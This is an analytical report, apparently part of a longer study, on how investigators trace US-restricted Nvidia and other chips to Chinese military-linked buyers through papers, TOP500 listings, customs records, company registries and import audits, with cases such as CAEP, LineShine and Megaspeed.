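The evidence on domestic chips is more mixed. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in November 2026 that Huawei's and Cambricon's AI chips still trail Nvidia's and AMD's, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Deng expects the military adaptation work to run significantly faster on H200s than on Chinese chips. PLA units also kept requesting Nvidia hardware in 2025, even though Chinese rules encouraged them to buy domestic products and US controls had made American chips slower and more expensive to obtain. They probably wouldn't have done so if domestic chips had met their needs equally well.

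A PLA unit that prefers Nvidia chips could often use Huawei chips instead and accept slower results. Public procurement notices do not show what share of the PLA's computing runs on American chips, so they cannot establish how much it would lose without them.

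## Finding chips through research papers and supercomputer descriptions

Procurement records usually don't show whether a chip was delivered, but a research paper can show that it arrived and worked. Scientists who train a model or run a simulation normally state what hardware they used, so readers can judge the method's speed and repeat the experiment. Operators of large supercomputers often publish specifications too, because international rankings list them beside each machine's measured speed. Both kinds of disclosure are voluntary, and they have become riskier for Chinese institutions since US officials began citing supercomputer hardware in blacklisting decisions.

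### What a hardware statement establishes

An AI paper often describes its hardware in a single line giving the chip model, the number of chips and perhaps the training time. Researchers search for model names together with the names of laboratories, then check the authors' affiliations, the funding acknowledgements and the dates. The date of the experiment matters most, because a journal can take a year to publish a paper, and a chip that needed a licence by then may have been on open sale when the authors used it.

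The H200 has always needed a licence for China, so most of that problem doesn't apply to it. The Reuters review that NDTV carried in December 2025 covered papers and tenders. Its larger numbers came from weaker documents, and its best evidence of working chips came from a paper published that November, in which researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities (Sun Yat-Sen, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong) used four H200s to train a model that detects AI-generated images.

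| Document | H200s | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Paper by four institutions | 4 | The authors used the chips |
| Tender by a state-run AI institute in Hefei | 8 | The institute wanted them |
| Tender by a county-owned firm in Jiangsu | 384 | The firm wanted them by the end of 2025 |
| Filing by a data company in Hubei | About 1,000 (128 servers) | The company planned to install them |
| Tender for a computing hub in Urumqi | More than 8,000 | The developer planned to install them |

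The paper does not establish who owned the chips. It could have been any of the four institutions, or none of them if the authors rented a server in China or abroad. Detecting fake images is also an ordinary civilian research problem.

Any paper of this kind may describe rented chips, because renting is common. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, whose purchase of two H200s appears in the previous section, also signed five contracts for rented computing in 2026. Its cybersecurity school paid 441,700 yuan for seven months on a server with eight H200s, or about 7,900 yuan per chip per month, and signed a second contract on nearly the same terms. The university's management school agreed to pay 437,350 yuan for each of its own H200s, enough to rent one for about four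 and a half years at that rate. A paper from the cybersecurity school reporting results on eight H200s would therefore be good evidence that the school had access to the chips, but not that it owned them.

### The nuclear-weapons laboratory

The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), in Sichuan province, is China's main nuclear-weapons research institute. The United States put it on the Entity List in 1997, and in June 2020 added 17 of its aliases and ten organisations that it owned or ran. For the Wall Street Journal article *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban*, Lin and Strumpf (2023) checked CAEP's procurement documents and its scientists' papers.

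They found that CAEP had bought American chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, all from resellers in China. Many of the chips went to a laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes modelling nuclear explosions. In a November 2020 tender, CAEP asked for systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips. Four of the Nvidia chips were V100s, the data-centre accelerators that preceded the A100.

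The papers also provide evidence that the chips were used. At least 34 of them, published over a decade, referred to American chips, and nuclear experts judged that the research in at least seven could help maintain a weapons stockpile. Six of the seven concerned inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers set off small fusion reactions like those in a thermonuclear weapon. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who reviewed the papers, said that countries use such experiments to refine the computer codes for their stockpiles when they cannot test warheads. The seventh had applications in explosion mechanics.

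This is better evidence of military relevance than in most cases, since the institute designs warheads and outside specialists read the work. But the hardware was mostly ordinary. One fusion paper from 2022 described an Intel Core i7-7800X and an Nvidia GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, both gaming PC parts. That graphics card performs only about 0.35 trillion double-precision operations a second, roughly a hundredth of an H100's rate, so it would be a poor choice for simulating a warhead. The scientists used American chips for tasks such as analysing data and improving the fusion devices.

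The V100s were more serious hardware, but they too fall below the thresholds for AI chips.

- Total processing performance: 125 trillion 16-bit operations × 16 = 2,000.
- Performance density: 2,000 ÷ 815 mm² = about 2.5.

Both figures fall below even the lower tier that BIS introduced in 2023. Together, the four V100s are slightly slower than one H100 at double-precision arithmetic. These sales were a problem because of the buyer's identity and its nuclear work.

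It is less clear that each sale broke the law. The Entity List restrictions cover items subject to the EAR, and Lin and Strumpf point out that a US-designed chip made overseas can fall outside those rules, so an investigator would have to find out where each chip was made. Nvidia replied that no company could track each of the millions of PCs sold worldwide. That answer is fair for a GTX 1080 Ti, which anyone could buy in a shop, but weaker for a data-centre chip like the V100.

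China's main nuclear-weapons laboratory obtained mass-market American chips despite being on the Entity List for a quarter of a century. The Journal's evidence does not show that the laboratory had a large stock of restricted accelerators, or that it could not have done the same work with other chips.

### Tianhe and the 2015 listing

Identifying the chips in China's largest supercomputers used to be easy. TOP500, a list published twice a year, ranks supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations in double precision. Owners submit their own results, and each entry normally lists the processors and any accelerators. TianHe-1A, which led the list in 2010, combined Intel processors with about 7,000 Nvidia accelerators. Tianhe-2, which led in 2013, used Intel processors and Intel coprocessors.

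When the US government put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015 for building these two machines, it also listed the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin that housed them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) required a licence for everything subject to the EAR but provided for case-by-case review of applications. The same rule set a presumption of denial for its seven Pakistani and Emirati additions.

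A later paper gives some support to the US belief that the machines were used for nuclear weapons work. In 2017, researchers at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, a CAEP affiliate in Beijing that works on warhead-design calculations, wrote about the key role of Intel chips in Tianhe-2 and in nuclear reactor analysis. The paper connects a weapons institute with the machine, but the nuclear work it describes is reactor analysis rather than weapons design.

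### The hypersonics centre and its Phytium processors

The China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC) in Mianyang studies how air flows around aircraft and missiles. It has been on the Entity List since 1999, and a PLA major general was running it in 2021. Designing a hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, means analysing hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag, far more than engineers can afford to test physically. In 2015, Chen reported in *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons* that Ye Youda, a scientist at the state aerodynamics laboratory in Mianyang, had complained in the *Chinese Science Bulletin* of a shortage of computing power for this work. The project's computer reportedly ran at a tenth of the speed of its American counterpart.

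CARDC unveiled a new supercomputer in May 2016. In April 2021 the Washington Post traced the machine's processors, using a different kind of evidence for each step of its argument (republished by University of Colorado Boulder, 2021).

1. CARDC scientists published papers in 2018 and 2019 stating that they had run their calculations on Phytium 1500 and 2000 series chips. This is strong evidence, because the machine's users identified the chips themselves.
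2. Phytium is a Chinese company with close state and military ties. Business records showed that a state electronics group, the Tianjin supercomputing centre and the Tianjin city government had founded it in 2014.
3. Phytium designed chips with American software. Cadence, a Californian design-tool company that later faced a criminal case over sales to NUDT, had given Phytium a "best paper" award in 2018 for explaining how it used Cadence's tools.
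4. Two Taiwanese companies made the chips. Alchip completed the designs and TSMC manufactured them.
5. Former US officials and Western analysts said the computer simulated hypersonic vehicles. The papers did not discuss hypersonic weapons, so this step depends on the sources' word and on CARDC's wider work.

The Post said the trade was legal at the time. Alchip's finance chief told the newspaper that Phytium had signed an agreement saying its chips were not for military use. TSMC said it knew of none of its products being destined for military use.

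Phytium's processors are general-purpose CPUs, the kind that run servers and desktop computers, although the case comes up in arguments about AI chips. The PLA benefited from American design software and TSMC's factories. No American accelerator was involved, so controls on the A100 or H100 would not have prevented this.

A paper can also show that an Nvidia chip was used in a weapon-related device without showing that anyone broke the AI chip rules. South China Morning Post's *How Chinese scientists rigged a low-cost AI computer chip* describes a 2024 paper in which a team led by Sun Ximing put an Nvidia Jetson TX2i module into the control system of a hypersonic engine. The module costs a few hundred dollars and has about a fiftieth of an H100's single-precision speed. The newspaper said the module was free of US export controls, though the military end-use rule might still have applied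 if the seller knew it was for a missile engine.

### The 2021 listing and the retreat from public rankings

On 8 April 2021, the day after the Post published its findings online, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added seven Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List. Four were the national centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The other three designed processors: Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for licences to supply any of the seven. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (BIS, 2021) states that they had procured American items for activities supporting "China's military actors", military modernisation "and/or" programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Because that wording covers all seven together, it does not show whether a particular centre ran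 weapons simulations or merely served a military customer.

*Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*, an article from the trade site The Next Platform, cites a source close to the projects who confirmed that two Chinese supercomputers had passed one exaflop, a million trillion calculations a second, in March 2021. The machines used different Chinese processor designs and would have been the first in the world to reach that speed. China chose not to publicize the achievement, and neither machine appeared on the TOP500 list.

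The listing came the month after the benchmark runs and is a plausible cause of the silence, because a ranking entry would have drawn more attention to the chips and their foreign manufacturers. But the evidence for a motive is circumstantial, and the operators could have decided to keep quiet before April.

When the Guangzhou centre unveiled a machine called Tianhe Xingyi, it published neither a benchmark score nor the name of the processor, so outsiders had to guess. Tom's Hardware relayed The Next Platform's belief that the machine used successors to the Phytium processor and to a Chinese accelerator called Matrix. A claim that such a machine contains smuggled Nvidia chips is also a guess unless its users have named the hardware in their papers.

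### LineShine

The silence ended in June 2026, when LineShine, a previously unlisted machine in Shenzhen, entered the ranking in first place. It was the first Chinese system to lead since 2017. TOP500 (2026) lists its Linpack speed as 2.198 exaflops, more than 20% above the American machine in second place. LineShine's theoretical peak is about 27 times the 100-petaflop threshold in the US regulatory definition of a supercomputer.

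Jack Dongarra, who created the Linpack benchmark and helped found TOP500, published a technical description the same day. In Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, the machine has no separate accelerators. It uses a custom processor called the LX2, with 304 cores and built-in units for matrix arithmetic. The public figures allow a check on that description:

- Number of processors: 13,789,440 cores ÷ 304 cores each = 45,360.
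- Combined peak speed: 45,360 × 60.3 trillion = 2.735 exaflops.

TOP500 lists a peak of 2.736 exaflops, so the LX2s account for all of it. The benchmark run is also consistent with the stated memory. Linpack had to store a square table of numbers with 37.6 million rows. At eight bytes per number, that takes 11.3 petabytes, and the machine has about 13. These figures all come from the operator, so the checks are more likely to catch a careless exaggeration than a deliberate one. Dongarra's text also has small inconsistencies, including two figures for the fast memory on each processor.

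The public account is weakest on where the processor came from. Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) calls the system "fully domestic" and credits American sanctions with spurring its development. Dongarra writes that the exact model, manufacturer and fabrication process "are not stated". Jon Peddie Research (2026) notes that the ranking names no chip vendor, though the firm's founder has attributed the LX2 to Huawei. Tom's Hardware reported before the ranking that the Shenzhen centre would not disclose the developer. Without knowing which factory made the chips, one cannot rule out foreign manufacturing or controlled equipment in the supply chain.

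This matters legally because LineShine's builder is a blacklisted organisation. TOP500 credits the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, a name that BIS listed in 2021 as an alias of the Shenzhen supercomputing centre. According to Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong-developed LineShine tops latest TOP500 supercomputer ranking* (2026), the chief designer is Lu Yutong, who directs both the Shenzhen centre and the Guangzhou centre that BIS had listed in 2015. Any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary cable, would have needed a licence to reach the project.

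Dongarra's list of applications includes climate prediction, drug screening and a simulation of the human brain, but no military project. It also includes simulations of airflow around a complete aircraft and turbulence near a wall, which share much of their physics with missile design. The machine is clearly capable of that kind of military work, but this isn't evidence that anyone uses it that way.

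LineShine is much better suited to simulation than to training AI models, as a comparison with H100s shows. The figures in the H100 column and those for the LX2 both include the chips' matrix units.

| Type of calculation | LineShine's theoretical peak | H100s with the same peak |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, for most physical simulation | 2.7 exaflops | About 41,000 |
| 16-bit, for AI training | 11 exaflops | About 11,000 |

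For AI work, then, the world's top-ranked supercomputer has about 5% of the capacity of the H20s that China lawfully imported up to April 2025. Experts who spoke to Reuters for *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) similarly suggested that the result showed more about China's wish to appear self-sufficient than about its position in AI.

### Zhengzhou and domestic accelerators

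China has also built large AI clusters without Nvidia chips. On 14 April 2026 the national supercomputing network's main site in Zhengzhou began full operation with 60,000 domestic accelerators. Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026) reports that trial operation began on 5 February with just over 30,000 chips. The accelerators came from Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker that the United States put on its Entity List in 2019, Chik reported in the South China Morning Post. Zhengzhou's national supercomputing centre is also on the list, but being in the same city does not establish that it runs this site.

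Both accounts of the cluster come from the state broadcaster, and there is no TOP500 result for the site to check them against. TOP500 (2026) reported no other big Chinese system in its November list. The number of cards also means little without their speed. For example, 60,000 accelerators with a fifth of an H100's performance would equal 12,000 H100s. The same caution applies to the Sugon 8000. Wang and Ma (2026) report in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* that it can support more than 100,000 domestic cards, but this is its design capacity, not the number installed.

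LineShine nevertheless shows that China can build a machine for large double-precision simulations, including those useful for nuclear and hypersonic weapons, without diverted American accelerators, so Chinese supercomputing as a whole does not depend on them. If the state media figures are right, Zhengzhou shows that China can also assemble domestic AI chips in large numbers. Neither machine shows whether other Chinese users rely on smuggled chips, and some buyers plan to combine these with domestic ones. The proposed Urumqi hub would put its 8,000 H200s alongside 4,500 servers containing Huawei accelerators.

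### Why smaller clusters are harder to trace

A national supercomputer needs a large building and tens of megawatts of power, and its operators usually want some publicity. But a server with eight H200s fits in an ordinary equipment rack and will never appear on TOP500. Even the 384 chips in the Jiangsu tender are about a quarter of what the broadest reading of the US definition of a supercomputer requires.

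Small systems can still do work of military interest. In April 2026 an institute at Northwestern Polytechnical paid 375,000 yuan for computing services that required at least 24 A100s, according to AsiaOne. The services were for structural and fluid-dynamics simulation, which could serve the university's missile and aircraft research. Together, 24 A100s offer less than half a petaflop in double precision, a tiny fraction of LineShine's performance, but many engineering calculations need no more. The contract did not identify the object the institute wanted to simulate.

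Blacklisted supercomputing centres also buy small Nvidia systems. In June 2026 the Jinan centre named a winning bidder for an order of RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). The price was 148,500 yuan, about $22,000, enough for a handful of machines. The notice gave the quantity only as "one batch" and did not specify whether the cards were the standard 5090, which needs a licence for China, or the slower version that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Because the centre is on the Entity List, either version could require a licence. The order is not evidence of which chips the centre's large computers use.

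A paper's hardware statement may be the only public trace of a small cluster, and authors can easily omit it or write "a GPU server". Military laboratories also keep their most sensitive results out of journals. Counts based on published papers are therefore minimums, and finding no restricted chips in a laboratory's papers is weak evidence that it has none.

Sometimes reporters know that a laboratory has chips and that it does military research, but have not publicly connected the two. *輝達晶片驚傳大量流入共軍實驗室協助攻台研究* (張, 2026), from Taiwan, relays a television interview with Paul Mozur of The New York Times about Zhejiang Lab, a research institute linked to Alibaba. Mozur said the laboratory had obtained large numbers of Nvidia chips and was doing military research. Its papers covered drone swarms and automated cyberattacks, and one was about repelling an aircraft carrier group coming to the aid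 of an island that had declared independence. 張 calls the institute a PLA laboratory, which goes further than Mozur's quoted description.

The papers are good evidence of military research, and a carrier group defending such an island leaves little doubt about the scenario. Linking the Nvidia chips to that research would require a description of the hardware in the same papers, a computing log, or a witness from the laboratory. The type of project also matters, because training a drone swarm in simulation can occupy many accelerators for days, while a war game about a carrier group might run on an ordinary desktop computer.

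## Following shipments, company owners and missing hardware

Investigators can use customs data to see chips moving towards China, and company registries to find out who controlled a middleman. They can also compare the chips a company imported with those it has installed to see whether any are missing. These methods cover the part of a chip's route before it appears in a Chinese buyer's tender or research paper. They work best together, because each can mislead in ways that another may reveal.

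### What customs data records

Importers and exporters file a declaration for each shipment, which normally gives the sender, receiver, date, countries involved, product code, quantity, value and a short description of the goods. Some governments release these declarations or let data companies sell them, so researchers can search them for chip names as they do procurement notices. Coverage varies by country and means of transport. The United States makes cargo lists public for ships but not for aircraft, and sellers usually send expensive servers by air.

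Product codes are too broad to identify restricted chips. In the six-digit system that most countries share, 8471.50, a common code for servers, covers both an ordinary office machine and a server with eight H200s. Shippers often declare loose accelerator boards under 8473.30, a code for computer parts of all kinds. Researchers therefore depend on the shipper's written description, which may be as short as "server".

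A sales record that doesn't name the chips in a server can still show that they were restricted if it includes the server's model number. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes Chinese tax invoices for 276 Super Micro and 32 Dell servers, which a firm called Sharetronic sold to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million. The invoices did not name the chips, but every chip the servers might have contained was under US export controls at the time.

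Prices also help determine whether "one unit" means a single chip, a server with eight chips or a rack with 72. Sharetronic's servers averaged about $300,000 each, so a unit declared at that price is probably a server. A unit declared at $40,000 is more likely to be a single chip, and one at $3 million is probably a full rack.

Re-exports can inflate trade totals. Suppose a $300,000 server with eight chips is shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, then to Vietnam and finally to Hong Kong. Each of the three destinations records an import, so a researcher who adds them up gets $900,000 and 24 chips. Serial numbers would solve the problem, but trade data seldom includes them. It is safer to count only arrivals in the last country on the route, or to match each export with the import that preceded it.

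The declared destination may also be only the next stop. In March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the question about Nvidia servers that companies had sent from Singapore to Malaysia was whether Malaysia "was a final destination or from Malaysia it went to somewhere else" (Fortune, 2025). *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from the Ministry of Home Affairs, explains that the police could not rely on the companies' declarations. The police needed records from the countries where the servers originated and ended up, and they asked the United States and others for help. Outside researchers cannot make such requests, so they will often be unable to trace servers beyond the declared destination.

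### C4ADS's 50 shipments

C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each. That is slightly less than the price of one Sharetronic server, so the typical shipment was probably a single server or a few loose chips.

These records are better evidence than a tender because they concern goods in transit. They also name the chips, and an exporter has little reason to falsely declare a restricted chip in a shipment to Hong Kong. The exporters may have declared the chips openly because the customs officers they dealt with were not enforcing American law. Singapore's government, for example, states that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

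Whether a shipment was legal depends on its date and the chip model, since most Chinese customers could lawfully buy the A800 until October 2023. A shipment to Hong Kong may have gone on to another country. The consignee in a customs record is often a freight company or trader, so the data seldom shows which organisation used the chip.

A search for chip names misses shipments that smugglers have labelled as something else. The $13.4 million is about 0.3% of the value of the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported over roughly the same period. If Megaspeed diverted chips on a large scale, a search for openly declared shipments to China has missed most of them.

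### Company registries and the supplier network

A company registry normally records a firm's founding date, address, directors, shareholders and capital. Researchers use it to find out who is behind a supplier they have never heard of. WireScreen (2026) describes the method in a study of the companies that won contracts to supply Nvidia hardware to Tsinghua University in Beijing. In outline, it goes like this:

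1. Look up the supplier's registration number. Every Chinese company has a Unified Social Credit Code, which prevents confusion between firms with similar names.
2. List the shareholders, then the shareholders' own shareholders, until the chain ends in a person or a state body.
3. List the managers and the other firms they run.
4. Search for firms with the same telephone number, email address or office.
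5. Check every firm found against the Entity List and records of sales to the military.

WireScreen's figure of 374 firms behind PLA purchases is not a count of smugglers or of companies known to have handled a restricted chip. In the Tsinghua study, WireScreen says its method found companies that "may participate" in the supply chain but never appear in the procurement data. A company on this kind of supply-chain map may have won a contract, owned part of the winner or only shared an address with it, so readers should check which link applies.

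Apparent links between companies can be false. Chinese registries publish managers' names without their identity numbers, and thousands of people share the most common names. Hundreds of unrelated start-ups may register at one business park, and an accountant may put the same telephone number on every client's filing. A match on two or three independent details is much stronger evidence of a link than a match on one.

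Nominees cause the opposite error by hiding a real link. A nominee holds shares or a directorship for someone else, so a registry entry can be formally correct without showing who controls the company. Using nominees is often legitimate. Singapore, for example, requires every company to have a director who lives there, and service firms routinely provide one for foreign owners. Singapore also requires companies to keep a register of their real controllers, but the public cannot inspect it.

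WireScreen and C4ADS both found suppliers that seemed unlikely to be selling advanced servers. Some of Tsinghua's suppliers were recently formed firms, and C4ADS reports that chips for Chinese universities passed through "uncredentialed companies". But the usual signs of a shell company all have ordinary explanations too.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The firm is only months older than its first big contract | Somebody may have set it up for that deal | AI hardware is a new market with many new firms |
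| It has one or two employees and sells millions of dollars' worth of servers | It could not install or service them itself | It is a broker and subcontracts the work |
| It has no history or qualifications in computing | The real seller may be someone else | The owners have changed business |
| It shares a manager, telephone number or address with another bidder | One person may control both | They use the same office or accountant |
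| Its founder leaves on paper but keeps giving instructions | The registered owner may be a nominee | The founder is advising during a handover |

A firm with most of these signs deserves a closer look, but the signs don't prove smuggling, because a shell company can resell lawful stock. Large, well-known distributors can also sell smuggled chips, so a firm without these signs may still be involved.

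### Megaspeed and its owners

Megaspeed International rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Its clients include the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Thairath Online's summary of a December 2025 Bloomberg investigation. Renting chips located outside China to a Chinese company was generally lawful at that time, so having Alibaba as a client is not a sign of smuggling.

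Tom's Hardware, citing The New York Times, traces Megaspeed to an offshore unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state-backed investors, set up in Singapore in 2023. Megaspeed's leader, Alice Huang, was little known in the AI or hardware industries when she committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that only two employees were in the Singapore office when the newspaper's reporters visited on a weekday.

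Having two people in its head office does not show that Megaspeed was a shell company, because a cloud company's engineers work at its data centres. The same staffing would be strong evidence against a firm that claimed to build servers. Megaspeed also had real machines and a large paying customer, so "shell" describes it poorly. It is harder to tell whether this working business also served as cover for diverting chips.

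Megaspeed's ownership matters because the US rules depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If Megaspeed's parent was headquartered in China, exporters would have needed a licence to supply it with restricted chips from November 2023, even if the chips never left Malaysia. Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that its owners ran it entirely from outside China, according to Crypto News Navigator. C4ADS studied the corporate records and found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Both statements can be true, because a shareholder outside China can have ties to a company or official inside it. C4ADS's finding does not establish that the licence rule applied, since an owner can have such ties without being a parent company headquartered in China.

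A company registry can't establish who controls a company, as Alice Huang's case shows. Her career suggests that she is the unnamed executive in a later US indictment who gave up the post of managing director in November 2023. Yet when American agents interviewed her in June 2025, both the US and Singapore governments regarded her as the company's chief executive. Singapore's police later concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. A researcher who relied on the list of directors would also have underestimated it.

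### Comparing imports with installed chips

In the third method, an investigator adds up a company's imports, subtracts everything it lawfully exported or returned, and compares the remainder with the machines on its premises. Customs data records the imports, but somebody has to visit the data centres to count the machines.

Using Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 GPUs during its site visits.

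- Unexplained chips: 136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000, or 37% of the imports.
- Average import price: $4.6 billion ÷ 136,000 = about $34,000.
- Value of the unexplained chips: 50,000 × $34,000 = about $1.7 billion.

Fifty thousand chips would fill 6,250 servers at eight chips each, or almost 700 racks at 72 chips each. That is too much equipment to misplace in a storeroom, but it would fit in a few warehouses.

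The 50,000 figure could also refer to an error in a sales count, as Stanciuc (2026) describes it in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, a summary of later Bloomberg reporting. Nvidia had told US officials how many chips its hardware partners, which build its chips into servers, had sold to Megaspeed, and the number was 50,000 too low. A gap in a sales count might mean that Megaspeed bought servers through middlemen whom Nvidia did not connect with it. The chips could then be in Megaspeed's data centres even though they were missing from Nvidia's records. A gap in a count of installed machines is more worrying, because it means that nobody has seen the hardware.

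Several explanations would fit either gap, and some are entirely lawful.

| Where the chips might be | Would it be lawful? | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| In crates, waiting for a building or a power supply | Yes | Serial numbers read from opened crates |
| At data centres that Nvidia did not visit | Yes | A visit, a lease or electricity bills |
| In one place, but counted on entry to both Malaysia and Indonesia | Yes | Matching dates and quantities in the two sets of data |
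| Back with the manufacturer for repair | Yes | Return and replacement records |
| With a buyer in a third country | Depends on the country and the buyer | Export declarations and the buyer's confirmation |
| In China, with Megaspeed's knowledge | No, unless licensed | Serial numbers found there, payments, messages |
| In China, after a buyer deceived Megaspeed | No, but the buyer may bear the blame | The contract and the buyer's later sales |

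Double counting could explain the whole gap only if Megaspeed had moved 50,000 of 86,000 real chips from one country to the other, which is a lot for a company trying to rent them out. Storage is a more plausible explanation, because the company had bought most of its hardware recently, and Blackwell racks need liquid cooling and far more power than older servers. Buildings with both were scarce.

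Nvidia's answers have changed. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. The next month it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. Nvidia told US officials that it had been to the sites of eight data-centre operators, but two of the eight denied holding any Megaspeed equipment, according to Stanciuc. Nvidia would not discuss the discrepancy with Bloomberg. It gave no chip count or list of serial numbers to support its claim about the warehouses, so the claim is only an assurance from a seller with a strong interest in finding nothing wrong.

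Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had blacklisted Megaspeed because it would not open some boxes, according to an article linked in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). Although the refusal does not show what the boxes contained, it is more suspicious than a gap in customs data because Megaspeed could have quickly cleared up the doubt by opening them.

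Epoch AI treats the affair as part of the growing evidence of large-scale diversion by cloud companies, but writes that Bloomberg's reporting only "insinuates" a shortfall. Even a confirmed shortfall of 50,000 chips would not show that 50,000 chips had reached China, which matters when including the case in a national total.

### Purchases after Nvidia's ban

Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a Blackwell model, that November. They were worth about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 each, which is a believable price for this chip.

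Nvidia's spokesman said that the Commerce Department had since allowed the company to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. Spare parts can't account for 17,544 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, which would fill about 244 racks. The import does not prove that Nvidia broke its own ban, because other firms build and sell the racks, and one of them may have been filling an old order or selling to an intermediary. Bloomberg's $4.6 billion total runs to November 2025, so it probably includes the $787 million.

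How Nvidia understood the ban is also unclear. In November 2025 the company said it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and the government had said no. In about August 2026 its general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026.

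Internal records that Reuters reviewed may help explain the late purchase. *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (AsiaOne, 2026) values the contracts in these records at $13.3 billion, all for Nvidia hardware under US export controls on China. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they include $3.6 billion in deposits from an Alibaba subsidiary and an $804 million order for GB300s from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The values of the GB300 order and the November imports are within about 2% of each other, so they might be the same hardware. If they are, Nvidia's ban would have failed because Megaspeed bought from another seller. The similar values can't confirm the match, though a shipping reference or serial number could.

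The $13.3 billion in contracts is almost three times the value of the imports Bloomberg found. Contracts include orders that no one filled, and they can count the same server twice, once when Megaspeed buys it and again when a customer pays to use it. Alibaba's deposits are what one would expect from a large customer renting chips abroad. Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026) notes that the records did not show the hardware reaching China.

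Financing records have provided better evidence of location. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) describes Chinese records in which a borrower pledged a 72-chip GB300 rack at a Shanghai facility as security for a $14 million loan. A separate record lists a server with GB200s, another Blackwell model, at the same facility. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said it had shipped the racks to Malaysia under an export licence. If the records and Gigabyte's account are both accurate, hardware lawfully exported to Malaysia ended up in a Chinese data centre.

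A lender has good reason to check that its collateral exists, so a loan record is stronger evidence than an order. But at the price Megaspeed paid per chip, a 72-chip rack is worth about $3.2 million, less than a quarter of the loan. The borrower may have also pledged other property, or smuggled racks may sell in China for several times the normal price. The rack is evidence of diversion through Malaysia, but it is evidence against Megaspeed only if a serial number or invoice links it to the company.

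### How the official inquiry unfolded

The US Departments of Commerce and Justice gave their own chronology in *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026), released on 16 November. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of what Megaspeed had bought, whether from Nvidia itself or through other sellers. Nvidia added the company to its "no sell" list in June. The order of events suggests that the request prompted the ban, although the departments do not say so.

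Singapore's police and customs service had separately begun investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers. On 24 June, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed's premises in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs calls this a voluntary check and says Singapore had not previously known of American interest in the company. The Singapore police interviewed Huang the same day and took her passport.

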